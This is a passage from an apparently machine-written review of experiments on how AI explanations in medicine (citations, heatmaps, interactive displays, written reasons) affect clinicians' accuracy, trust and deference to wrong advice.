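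The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When only the physicians or only the AI had been right, the physicians ended up with the right answer nearly two-thirds of the time (relative AI reliance was 64.3 per cent and relative self-reliance 64.6 per cent).

Within those averages, the results differed greatly depending on whether the physicians thought the passages supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one passage supported the AI's answer. When the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 93 of 121 cases where they saw support and in 17 of 50 where they saw none.

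The experiment made these physicians rate every passage, so they had not skipped the check. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians mistook passages about the right disease or drug for passages that established the answer. A true sentence about an opacity can mislead in the same way.

The figures for wrong advice come from 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have read the passages generously. In that case, the ratings would be a result of the persuasion rather than its cause. No group saw the answers without citations, so it is unclear how much the passages contributed to the overall gain.

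### What ratings leave out

Studies that compare types of explanation often don't test whether clinicians notice AI mistakes. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) recruited 39 nurses and physicians from two American health systems. A program had flagged five invented patients as likely to deteriorate within 24 hours, and for each one the participants saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a rule giving conditions sufficient for the prediction.

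On a scale from −2 to +2, participants agreed that the attribution had increased their trust in the program (0.54), more than the counterfactual (0.37) or the rule (0.30). They also found it the easiest to understand. Before and after each explanation, they ranked the five measurements that mattered most for the patient's risk. The attribution changed the most places in the ranking (0.81 on average, compared with 0.68 for the rule and 0.54 for the counterfactual). Thirty of the 39 wanted an attribution to show only the top few factors, and 18 wanted to see more than one type of explanation together.

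But a clinician had checked beforehand that all five patients looked high-risk, so the participants had no false alarm to catch. Brown and colleagues also did not measure whether the changed rankings were better. Their results are a reasonable guide to what a short default view should contain, but they don't show that an attribution would help a nurse dismiss a bad alert. The extra trust would be harmful if it made her less likely to question one.

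The layout of an explanation also matters to clinicians, mostly because it affects how much effort they need. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners diagnose 40 patients with lung disease. They presented an AI's reasoning as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text, and the AI made more mistakes in some sets of cases than in others. The tree took the least mental effort, the flowchart took the most time, and the doctors trusted and liked the highlighted text most. Accuracy did not differ significantly between layouts, but the doctors averaged 97.5 per cent with the more reliable AI and 95.5 per cent with the less reliable one, so they made too few errors for any layout to prevent many.

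Clinicians may be able to check one part of an explanation but not another. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about a program that stages cancer by its size and spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions and exposed errors there, but did not let them judge how the program got from the lesions to a stage. They most trusted the explanation that followed clinical reasoning in the greatest depth, but it also increased their cognitive load.

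An explanation may also fail to address what the doctor wants to know. This probably happened in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, by Nagendran and colleagues. In the experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors saw 16 patients with sepsis on a screen, the first four for practice. For each patient, they chose the next hour's dose of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors chose unaided, and by 85 when an explanation was added. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. The doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness.

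The program sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. Its explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient came closest to the group's average. The list showed why the patient belonged to the group but not why the group should receive that much fluid. A doctor who suspected that the dose was too high could not have used the list to check. Sepsis treatment has no agreed correct dose, so the experiment could not count errors, but it's hard to see how such an explanation could have prevented any.

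### What should "show more" reveal?

Clinicians who press a "show more" button will often be unsure, and so easier to persuade. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment outside medicine, people followed the AI's advice more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically, whether the advice was right or wrong. They probably asked when they were uncertain. A button that reveals only more reasons for the same answer is likely to push unsure clinicians towards that answer, as the text did in Kayser and colleagues' experiment. The extra detail should instead give them a fair chance of finding out when the AI is wrong.

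Explanations could link each sentence to the place on the film, or the entry in the record, that it describes. The results for text combined with heatmaps support this, though only among doctors and students who were not radiologists. Clinicians should be able to hide the marks on the image, since the outlines in the breast-ultrasound experiment may have misled readers. Explanations that link to guidelines should also distinguish passages that establish the answer from those that only concern the same disease. Chanda and colleagues propose showing this distinction and warning clinicians when the search for sources has found little.

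The detail should also include whatever distinguishes the AI's diagnosis from the closest alternatives. No experiment described here tested this directly, so it is an inference from three failures: true descriptions that fitted several diseases, example films that showed only the AI's choice, and on-topic citations that proved nothing. If the display lists alternative diagnoses, it should include a warning that the list may be incomplete, since radiologists usually followed the ranked list of five when it was wrong.

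For the 70-year-old's film, the first click might outline the shadow and note that pneumonia, fluid and collapsed lung could all cause it. Below that, the display would list the signs that tell them apart. Fluid usually has a curved upper edge, and a collapsed lung tends to pull neighbouring structures towards it. The radiologist can check the film for both signs in a few seconds. The display should label these signs as textbook knowledge. If neither sign is clear, the most useful message would be "This film does not separate pneumonia from fluid", because a chest ultrasound probably would.

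## Have interactive explanations done better than static ones?

Clinicians who can question a program seem likely to catch more of its mistakes than those who can only read its output. However, few studies with clinicians compare an interactive program with a static screen that shows the same prediction and information. Without that comparison, if doctors do better with an interactive program than with a plain patient record, the reason could be the AI's prediction, a clearer layout, extra information or the interactivity.

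### AICare compared with a plain record

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* reports a test of AICare, a program that researchers at Peking University and elsewhere built for kidney and obstetric departments. AICare predicts the risk of death within a year for patients on long-term dialysis and the risk of birth before 37 weeks for women expecting more than one baby.

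Its main feature is a line graph of the patient's predicted risk from visit to visit, with the most influential measurements drawn over it. Hovering over a visit shows the exact figures for that day. A searchable list ranks all the inputs by importance, and clicking one, such as the blood protein albumin, adds its history to the graph. The doctor can then see whether the risk rose as the albumin fell. A language model writes a short recommendation that names the main factors, describes the trend and suggests what to investigate. A separate cohort view plots one measurement against its importance and the predicted risk across a sample of patients, which helps the doctor judge whether this patient's value is unusual.

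Sixteen people took part in the study, 13 from kidney departments and three from obstetrics. Most were doctors, but the group included two nurses, two medical students and an intern. Each assessed ten real patients, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same kind of records. Nine used AICare first and seven used the summary first, which should roughly balance the effects of practice and tiredness.

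| | AICare | Static summary, no AI | p-value | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 41.6 | 47.5 | 0.023 | 16 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.29 | 0.018 | 16 |
| Seconds per patient | 118 | 113 | 0.774 | 12 |
| Correct assessments | 72.5% | 62.5% | 0.619 | 8 |

Because the summary had no AI, these results describe AICare as a whole. The lower workload could come from having a prediction to start from, from the written recommendation, or from seeing a graph instead of a table of numbers. The clinicians' comments point mostly to the graph. One trainee called the risk trends "very intuitive" and contrasted them with the effort of reading tables, an advantage a printed graph would share.

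Eight clinicians each judged five patients with each display, so the ten-point difference in accuracy is 29 correct answers out of 40 with AICare against 25 without it. Among the five senior clinicians, correct answers rose from 14 to 20 out of 25. Among the three juniors, they fell from 11 to 9 out of 15. Average confidence rose in both groups. It would be a serious fault if AICare made juniors more confident and less accurate, but a drop of two answers is weak evidence that it does.

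The researchers deliberately included patients whose risk AICare had got wrong, but they report no rate of overreliance. AICare's accuracy on these patients is also uncertain. The paper reports 80 per cent accuracy for the ten patients from this hospital and a specificity (the share of survivors correctly classed as low-risk) of 85.7 per cent, or six out of seven. But it lists five survivors among those ten patients and seven among the ten from the other kidney department, so the figures may belong to the other department.

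In screen recordings of 12 participants, seniors hovered over the graph 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 for juniors. They also moved more often between the patient's history and current values (1.7 times against 0.4) and paged further through the list of factors. The researchers conclude that seniors were testing the AI's logic, while juniors used the display to support their own analysis. Seniors took about 18 seconds longer per patient with AICare than without it, and juniors about 36 seconds less, though neither difference was significant.

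This contrast is weak evidence because only three of the 12 were juniors. It is also unclear who counted as a junior. The paper defines juniors as having five years' experience or less, but its participant list includes only five such people, while its tables count seven. Hovering also isn't necessarily checking. A clinician may hover just to read a value on a crowded chart, and several participants called the chart messy or overwhelming.

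The interviews are better evidence of what the visible detail contributed. The written recommendation for one patient cited a digestive disease, although its recorded value was zero. A chief physician noticed the contradiction and said that doctors could not trust such a conclusion. Another doctor saw that the model gave weight to sodium and to a hormone that controls calcium, which she didn't usually consider, and said this had "opened up my thinking". Both clinicians compared AICare's reasoning with something they could check or look up.

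AICare mostly lets clinicians control complexity by choosing which measurements to see and in how much detail. They can't yet change a value and see how the risk changes, but the researchers plan to add this.

### Choosing a treatment plan on the screen

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* comes closer to the comparison needed, because the researchers built static and interactive versions of the same sepsis risk display. They first joined six intensive-care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals, where doctors followed protocols for the first hours of treatment but differed widely over later decisions, such as how much fluid to give. One doctor called the unit "an evidence-free zone". The researchers then asked 25 fellows, doctors in the last stage of specialist training, to think aloud while planning treatment for four complicated patients.

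The software found the 100 past patients most similar to the one on the screen. The static display showed the share of those 100 who later received a vasopressor or, in another version, who died. The interactive display let the doctor select a plan, such as giving fluid without a vasopressor, and showed that share for only the similar patients who had received the plan. It also marked significant differences from the other plans and showed how common the plan had been.

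Doctors with two reasonable plans in mind could therefore compare them, which the static display didn't allow. One doctor selected their preferred plan, found that "pretty much nobody did that", and looked for another way to treat the patient's excess fluid. Another found no meaningful difference in mortality between the vasopressor options and took this as permission to follow the usual practice. The static display still influenced some decisions, as when a middling risk score helped some doctors decide to give a small trial dose of fluid and see how the patient responded.

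The interactive display gave no result when fewer than ten of the 100 similar patients had received a given plan. This avoided estimates based on too little data, but the researchers had chosen unusual patients, so doctors sometimes got no answer about the plan that interested them most. One said that the display had seemed the most promising but "just never really provided an answer".

The second drawback is more dangerous, because a doctor comparing treatments can mistake a correlation for a drug's effect. One doctor compared the plans for a man in his seventies, saw a lower risk of death among similar patients who had received diuretics (drugs that remove fluid), and concluded that "giving diuretics is the way to go". But the figures came from hospital records, so the difference could be due to which patients received diuretics rather than to the drugs themselves. The same doctor said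 that giving diuretics to a patient on vasopressors usually feels "a little bit of a bold thing" and that the display had helped. A static risk score can mislead in other ways, but it does not prompt a doctor to compare treatments.

Simply mentioning a treatment may also have had a strong effect. Twelve of the 19 doctors who saw an AI display for this man considered giving diuretics, and nine of the 12 gave them. Only one of the six doctors who had no AI considered them. All the AI displays for him mentioned diuretics, including one that simply recommended a treatment, so the effect did not depend on interactivity. A menu of plans can act as advice even when it is meant only to help doctors explore.

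The study can't show whether either version led to better decisions. It did not measure accuracy, each doctor saw only three of the seven displays, and only five or six doctors saw each display for a given patient. The interactive version also contained more information than the static one. The researchers suggest that future experiments remove one piece of information at a time from the same system, which would help separate the effects.

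### Direct comparisons outside medicine

Studies in other fields compare interactive and static explanations more directly, mostly with students and paid online workers. They can show what people tend to do with controls, but trained clinicians seeing a patient may behave differently.

The cleanest test of the effect of choice itself is a short paper by Mor Vered and colleagues in the workshop volume *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018). Thirty-six university students played military operators in charge of unmanned vehicles. For each task, a program recommended two plans, and the student picked the better one or rejected both. The program's reasoning came in three layers: the facts it had used, what it inferred from them, and what it predicted would happen. Students opened whichever layers they wanted in one version and went through them in a fixed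 order in the other.

The students who could choose were right 55.0 per cent of the time, against 50.6 per cent with the fixed order, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.31). They took about 15 per cent less time (p = 0.04) and rated their trust in the program higher, at 4.04 against 3.66 (p = 0.01). The paper also mentions a lower workload, but it reports only times and ratings of trust and usability, and the usability ratings hardly differed. The extra trust is not clearly a benefit, because the students were not clearly better at using the program's advice.

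*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested people's understanding of a program instead of their decisions. It gave 199 online participants an invented program that accepted or rejected university applicants. The interactive versions let people change an applicant's test scores and other details and watch the decision change, while the static versions let them browse 20 fixed applicants. Half of the versions also showed how the program added up its factors. A control group saw only a list of the factors. Everyone then answered 12 questions about how the program behaved. The averages below come from the paper's regression table.

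| | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of factors only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Static, decision only | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Static, with the sum shown | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, decision only | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, with the sum shown | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues estimated that interactive explanations gave participants about two more correct answers but took 4.75 minutes longer. However, their model appears to have counted the control group as a static explanation, because its baseline matches the average of the control group and the "decision only" static group. Comparing each interactive version with its static counterpart gives a smaller but still substantial gain of 1.5 to 1.8 correct answers, with a little over four extra minutes. But seven of the 12 questions asked what would happen if an applicant's details changed, a task the interactive versions let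 people practise. Trust did not differ between the groups, and some participants said they disliked having a machine make such a decision however well they understood it.

Understanding a program better doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions with it. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) measured decisions on a much larger scale, with 1,296 online workers for each of three tasks. In two tasks, people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release. In the third, they guessed someone's profession from a short biography. The static explanation coloured the features that influenced the AI's prediction. The interactive one also let people change the defendant's details or delete words from the biography to see whether the prediction changed.

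People with interactive explanations were no more accurate than people with static ones in any task, and they followed wrong predictions about as often, but they found the AI's help more useful in the two tasks about defendants. In one of those tasks, they named the defendant's age and type of offence as important to their decisions more often than people without interactive explanations, and earlier convictions less often. In the other, they named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues suggest that interaction may reinforce existing biases, but they also note that race was among the features most closely correlated with reoffending in that task's dataset, so naming it may have been partly reasonable.

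The different results are compatible. By moving sliders, a doctor could learn that a program's predicted risk rises steeply once lactate passes a certain level, and then do well in a quiz about the program. She still wouldn't know whether its prediction for a particular patient was right. What-if queries should help most when she has reason to doubt an input, such as the result from the delayed blood sample in the earlier sepsis example, and can check whether the prediction depends on it. None of these experiments tested that situation.

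Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) report the most favourable result for follow-up questions in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*. They gave 120 people heatmaps from three image-recognition networks. The networks gave identical answers for the same five pictures but relied on different parts of them, and participants had to work out from the heatmaps which network would be most accurate on new pictures. Half then discussed the heatmaps in a text chat, while the other half read about them for 15 minutes. The chat improved people's choices as well as their reported understanding, acceptance and trust. Reading improved none of these and lowered acceptance.

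The participants believed they were chatting with a machine, but a human expert was typing the replies. The experiment therefore shows what asking questions can achieve when an expert answers. A language model may give equally fluent replies that are wrong. The participants were also learning to read heatmaps in general, whereas a doctor would usually be asking about one patient. Zhang and colleagues mention another experiment, on scientific writing, in which conversational explanations improved productivity and sentence quality, though that system used templates and could handle only a limited set of requests. The lung-disease experiment by Chu and colleagues used a prototype conversational AI with clinicians, but it compared layouts of the AI's reasoning, so it doesn't show whether being able to ask questions helped.

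### Details that clinicians never open

Interactive explanations can fail because people don't use them. Before their main experiment, Liu and colleagues watched 15 university students try the controls. Some used them only when prompted, while others played with them for so long that the sessions overran. One student said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The researchers added a video showing how to use the controls and a counter to remind people how many cases they had used the controls on. Even with these additions, the interactive version didn't improve accuracy in the main experiment.

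A radiologist who agrees with the AI on a routine film has little reason to open the details of its explanation. But nothing prompts her to open them when she and the AI make the same mistake, either. This happened on ten of the 200 films in the earlier example, and an explanation that she opens only when she disagrees could not have helped with any of them. Evidence that might expose a shared mistake, such as a warning that the film is unlike those the AI learned from, therefore needs to appear without a click.

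Experiments are also harder to interpret when clinicians don't open the explanations. Suppose an extra view raises the share of AI errors clinicians catch from 30 to 50 per cent when they open it, but they open it in only a quarter of cases. The average share then rises only to 35 per cent. Detecting an effect a quarter of the size takes about 16 times as many decisions, so a small experiment would probably miss it. Comparing the cases in which clinicians opened the view with those in which they didn't would not solve this, because they tend to open details when a case is difficult, which could make a helpful view look harmful.

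### Questions that only confirm a first impression

Clinicians may also use controls to look for agreement. A chief physician in the AICare study used the program to see whether the data supported her line of thought. She called this verification, which it can be if she also looks for evidence against her idea. In the sepsis study, information such as risk scores, other doctors' choices and recommended plans made doctors more confident when it matched what they already planned. A doctor who saw that most others had also withheld fluids said it gave "a little reassurance". But common practice can be wrong, and the doctor and the earlier clinicians may have been following the same habit.

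Some questions feel like a check on a diagnosis but can hardly change its probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that a radiologist thinks pneumonia and heart failure are equally likely, and that a shadow at the base of the lung appears on 80 per cent of pneumonia films and 70 per cent of heart-failure films. If she asks the software whether it sees the shadow and the answer is yes, the probability of pneumonia rises only from 50 to 53 per cent. Suppose also that the heart looks enlarged on 20 per cent of pneumonia films and 70 per cent of heart-failure films. If she asks whether the heart looks enlarged, a no raises the probability of pneumonia to 73 per cent and a yes lowers it to 22 per cent. A radiologist who already suspects pneumonia would naturally ask about the shadow, and the expected yes will probably reassure her more than it should. An interface could offer the question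 about the heart beside the answer about the shadow.

People can also end up confirming the AI's impression instead of their own. In the sepsis study, some recommended plans surprised the doctors at first, but the doctors then thought of reasons to accept them. One doctor, puzzled that stopping both fluids and vasopressors had the best predicted outcome, guessed that a sedative might be causing the patient's low blood pressure, though the display hadn't mentioned one. The guess might have been right, and the doctor still chose to give some fluid. But when clinicians supply the missing reasons themselves, a wrong recommendation can seem well supported, and a program that lets them keep exploring gives them more material for such reasons.

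### Where the time goes

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people in the interactive conditions took 12 minutes, compared with 7 minutes in the other conditions, and were no more accurate. Interactive explanations also took much longer in the admissions experiment, but the students playing military operators were faster when they could choose how complex the explanations were. This is probably because they could skip material, while participants in the other two experiments were given more to do. Control over complexity may therefore save time, while control over exploration may add to it, though the evidence for a saving comes from one experiment with 36 students. AICare combined both kinds of control and made no clear difference to time.

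Exploration might be worth the time if clinicians needed it only while learning how a program behaves. One student in the pilot study by Liu and colleagues used the controls on the first few examples to find where the AI's prediction changed, and then felt no need for them. The main experiment gave one group interactive explanations during training and static ones afterwards. That group was no more accurate than the group given static explanations throughout.

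## Should the explanation adapt to the reader and the case, and who should decide?

The clinicians who would gain most from an explanation may be the ones who don't open it. An adaptive explanation avoids this problem by choosing for them. That only makes sense if readers respond differently to the same explanation and the software can identify which kind of reader is using it. There is good evidence that readers differ, but much less that software could identify those differences.

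### One explanation, three kinds of reader

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments on skin disease. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. The figures below come from the preprint. The journal figures quoted in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) are the same.

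In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether moles in photographs were melanomas or harmless. In the second, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students saw photographs of 34 skin conditions and listed up to three diagnoses, best guess first. Everyone judged 12 images. The AI was right on ten of them in the first experiment and on nine or ten in the second.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. All four showed the AI's prediction and its confidence, and three added something: a heatmap, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short list of reasons written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. Some participants recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the display, and the others saw it from the start.

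A separate image classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers gave that diagnosis to GPT-4V and asked for the reasons behind it. In one experiment they told GPT-4V that the reader was a lay person, and in the other that the reader was a medical expert with basic knowledge of dermatology. The written explanations were therefore already adapted to their audience, in the way a developer would probably try first.

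The table shows how the advice changed the lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With GPT-4V's reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

GPT-4V's reasons were both the most helpful and the most harmful. When the AI was wrong, they reduced lay people's accuracy significantly more than the prediction alone did (p = 0.035). In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is on the melanoma checklist that the researchers had just taught the participants, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

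On average, though, people did better with the written reasons than with the bare prediction, which is a problem for anyone who wants software to pick explanations by their results. The reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, the reasons would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58 per cent, of the time. When the AI was right less than roughly 60 per cent of the time, advice of any kind did lay people more harm than good. So wherever the advice is worth having, software that maximises average accuracy will choose the most persuasive explanation for the readers least able to check it. Average accuracy also gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm.

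The physicians' results were different. Without advice, their first-choice diagnosis was right on only 11.5 per cent of images. The bare prediction raised this by 25.8 points and GPT-4V's reasons by 17.7. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article (Zewe), reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. The averages were in that order, but the 8.1-point gap was not significant (p = 0.268). The data are compatible with the reasons being anywhere from 21 points worse than the bare prediction to 4 points better.

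Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues call the physicians resilient and credit their expertise. The result may partly reflect low accuracy, because physicians who are right 11.5 per cent of the time have little accuracy to lose. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

Physicians made limited use of good advice as well. The AI was right on about 79 per cent of the images, yet the physicians' first choice with advice was right on about 33 per cent. Their lists of three contained the right answer about 60 per cent of the time, up from 16 per cent, so they often seem to have added the AI's diagnosis below their first choice. This is a reasonable way to treat a suggestion about a photograph with no patient history, and it looks more like general caution than skill at spotting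 errors.

Comparing the medical students with the physicians is the fairest test of experience, since both groups did the same task. The students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, so less experienced readers seem to follow it more. The lay people's much larger swings, however, partly reflect an easier task with only two possible answers.

### Before or after the clinician's own judgement

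Xu and colleagues also compared people who diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's advice with people who saw the advice first. The second group later reconsidered each image with the advice hidden, so that everyone made two decisions.

Final accuracy did not clearly depend on the order. Physicians were an estimated 2 points less accurate when they judged first, with a range from 9 points lower to 5 points higher. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate loss of accuracy from judging first.

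The argument for having physicians judge before they see the AI's output rests on a measure of deference. The researchers called a participant deferential if the AI was also right on every image the participant got right. The share of deferential physicians was 19 points higher when GPT-4V's reasons came first than when the physicians judged first. Columbia DBMI describes physicians who saw the AI first as noticeably more likely to defer. But with 153 physicians spread over eight conditions, 19 points is three or four people. After adjustment for differences between participants, the gap was 12 points and not significant (p = 0.150). When the AI gave only a prediction, without reasons, the order made no difference.

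The measure can also label physicians deferential when they would have been wrong without the AI. Each physician saw only two or three images on which the AI was wrong. Someone who is right 11.5 per cent of the time unaided will miss all of those images about three times in four without seeing any advice, and will then usually count as deferential. The same flaw weakens another finding, that deferential people had been less accurate before they saw any advice. A participant who diagnosed a hard image correctly against the AI's advice automatically counted as both non-deferential and more accurate, so some of the link between deference and low accuracy comes from how deference was defined. Xu and colleagues may well be right to conclude that those who most need help are the most easily misled.

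The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. Zewe describes a variant in which the AI then points out other conditions to consider instead of supporting one. The evidence for either approach is suggestive at best, but recording the clinician's diagnosis first also lets the software detect whether she disagrees with it and respond.

### Should the wording be firmer for juniors?

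Francisco Maria Calisto and colleagues adapted the tone of the advice. *Personalized AI for Medical Diagnosis* (FMCalisto, 2023), on Calisto's own blog, describes agents that fit their tone and explanations to the clinician's experience. According to Simbo AI, a company that sells AI to medical practices, 52 clinicians diagnosed breast images in the experiment, divided into interns, juniors, middle-level clinicians and seniors.

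Simbo AI also reports, second-hand, that interns and junior clinicians made 39.2 per cent fewer errors with a more assertive agent than with ordinary AI output, while middle-level and senior clinicians made 5.5 per cent fewer with a more suggestive one. Both groups were reportedly nearly 1.4 times as fast.

These are relative reductions, so without the original error rates they don't show how many diagnoses changed. They also compare each adapted tone with ordinary output. To show that matching the tone to the reader helped, researchers would need results for juniors using the suggestive agent and seniors using the assertive one, because there would be no reason to adapt the tone if everyone did better with the assertive agent.

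Firm wording will reduce juniors' errors if the AI is usually right and they were ignoring it too often. The larger worry is that it will also make them more likely to follow the AI when it is wrong, and the medical students in the dermatology experiment already followed wrong advice more than the physicians did. The wording should be only as firm as the AI's confidence in the case warrants, and the same for every reader.

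### Can software tell readers apart?

Explanations can raise average accuracy while making some clinicians less accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking experiment, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent (p = 0.013) with explanations. But only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

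Showing explanations to the 34 dermatologists who improved and withholding them from the 20 who got worse would work only if the same people improved again the next time. If the experiment were repeated, different people might well improve. The 22 dermatologists with exactly the same score both times suggest that each participant judged rather few lesions, so one lesion more or less could move someone from "harmed" to "helped".

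Software could sort readers by something it knows in advance, such as job title or years in practice. The dermatology data give little support for using years. Columbia DBMI writes that the physicians' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". This holds for the comparison between students and physicians, but within the 153 physicians, years in practice did not reliably predict either accuracy or deference. (They averaged six years, so the sample had few old hands, and it may have been too small to show a trend.)

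A short reasoning test predicted deference better. It contains trick questions, such as how long 50 printers take to print 50 pages if 10 printers print 10 pages in 10 seconds. Each extra point on the test was associated with a fall of about 7 percentage points in the share of deferential physicians (p = 0.004). Hospitals are unlikely to make doctors take such a test before they can see an explanation.

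The software could instead learn from each clinician's record. This is slower than it sounds. Take the radiologist from the earlier example, who read 200 films. The films that reveal whether an AI misleads her are those where her first reading was right and the AI was wrong. There were ten of them, and she switched to the wrong answer on four. An estimate of 40 per cent from ten films has a standard error of about 15 points, so her true rate could easily be 15 per cent or 65 per cent. Cutting the standard error to 5 points would take about 96 such films:

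$$n = \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{0.05^2} = 96$$

At ten per 200 films, she would have to read about 1,900 films, recording her own reading first each time, and the hospital would have to establish the true diagnosis for all of them. By then an update may have changed which mistakes the AI makes.

Software can also quickly learn a clinician's habits, such as which panels she opens and which she closes at once. If it adapts to those habits, it will show an incurious reader less and less that might interest her.

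### What the clinician knows, and what she doesn't

Letting the clinician choose avoids most of these difficulties, because she knows which terms are unfamiliar and what she wants to check. She is also responsible for the decision. She can explain later why she closed the panel of similar cases, but if the software withheld it because it had classed her as an expert, she may have to account for an omission she never noticed.

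Language is clearly something readers should choose for themselves. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, which proposes principles for adapting explanations, draws on interviews with and observation of six German home-care nursing staff, chosen to vary in qualifications and language background. A nursing assistant who reads German slowly could change a setting, without an algorithm having to detect the difficulty. The paper also recommends that explanations sometimes prioritise a plausible account in context over full detail about the algorithm. This is risky for a clinician trying to catch an AI's mistake. GPT-4V's reasons were plausible and rarely mentioned a sign that wasn't in the picture, yet they misled lay people more than any other display did.

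Clinicians often don't know when they need help. If they open an explanation only when they are unsure, it will catch their errors only if they tend to doubt the diagnoses they get wrong. Among the physicians in the dermatology experiment, confidence and accuracy without AI were almost uncorrelated (0.08). The correlation rose to 0.49 with GPT-4V's reasons, the experiment's strongest evidence in favor of written explanations for doctors. But a physician who felt sure of a wrong diagnosis would have had no reason to ask for them. According to Zewe, written reasons also made lay people more confident in their wrong answers, so a first explanation can remove the doubt that would have led to a second look.

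Some clinicians won't ask because they don't engage with explanations at all. In *Explainable recommendation*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2021) watched 16 doctors and pharmacists from British oncology departments think aloud while screening prescriptions. A mock-up AI recommended confirming or rejecting each one, and some of its recommendations were wrong. The explanations came in five types, including counterfactuals and similar cases. The researchers counted a pattern of misplaced trust only if it appeared with all five, so changing the format probably wouldn't fix the problems.

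Naiseh and colleagues then worked with eight other doctors on remedies and arrived at five principles: design for engagement, challenge habitual actions, guide attention, add friction, and support training. Friction is a deliberate obstacle that slows users down before they accept or skip something. They point out that an explanation may need to distract people to get them to look at it, although distraction is normally a fault in software. They did not test the principles, and they expect the effect of such nudges to vary with personality.

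In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, senior clinicians explored the AICare graph more, though the evidence for this is weak. If the pattern is real and exploration is left entirely to clinicians, those who need the explanations least would examine them most.

### What could prompt the software to show more?

Software has better grounds for adapting to the case than to the reader. It can detect when its confidence is low, when the film is unlike those it was trained on, or when the clinician has recorded a different diagnosis. Xu and colleagues propose a system that would give a short rationale for routine cases and show similar cases or conflicting features when the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. They did not build or test it.

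The 200 films show what such a trigger would and would not catch. The radiologist disagreed with the AI on 30 films, and the AI was wrong on ten of those. It was also wrong on ten films where she had made the same mistake. Suppose, as an invented addition, that the AI had low confidence on 40 films, 12 where the two disagreed and 28 where they agreed, and that it was wrong on six films in each group.

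| What opens the detail | Films opened | AI errors covered |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 30 | 10 of 20 |
| Low confidence only | 40 | 12 of 20 |
| Either | 58 | 16 of 20 |

Together, the two triggers catch most of the errors and do not fire on 142 films. They miss the four films on which the AI was confidently wrong and the radiologist agreed with it. A trigger for unusual films might catch some of these. In the dermatology experiment, people tended to outperform the AI on images with atypical signs or unexpected features, while the AI tended to outperform people when the disease looked subtle.

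Covering an error gives the radiologist more to see on that film, but she may still miss the mistake. If the panel argues only for the AI's answer, it will push her towards that answer on all 30 films where they disagreed, which would help on 20 and harm on ten. It would do more harm than good for a specialist who is usually right when she disagrees. The panel should therefore set out the evidence for both readings, which also removes the need for the software to estimate her skill.

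Xu and colleagues also suggest that, for people who defer too readily to the AI, the system should request a second human opinion when its advice substantially changes their first assessment. This is a good idea because it counters the AI's influence, while every other trigger reinforces it. The radiologist changed her reading to match the AI's on 19 of the 200 films, and on four of them she had been right before. A colleague who reviewed those 19 films could catch all four errors, but would also have to review 15 changes that were improvements. The review would not help with the ten films where she and the AI both started out wrong.

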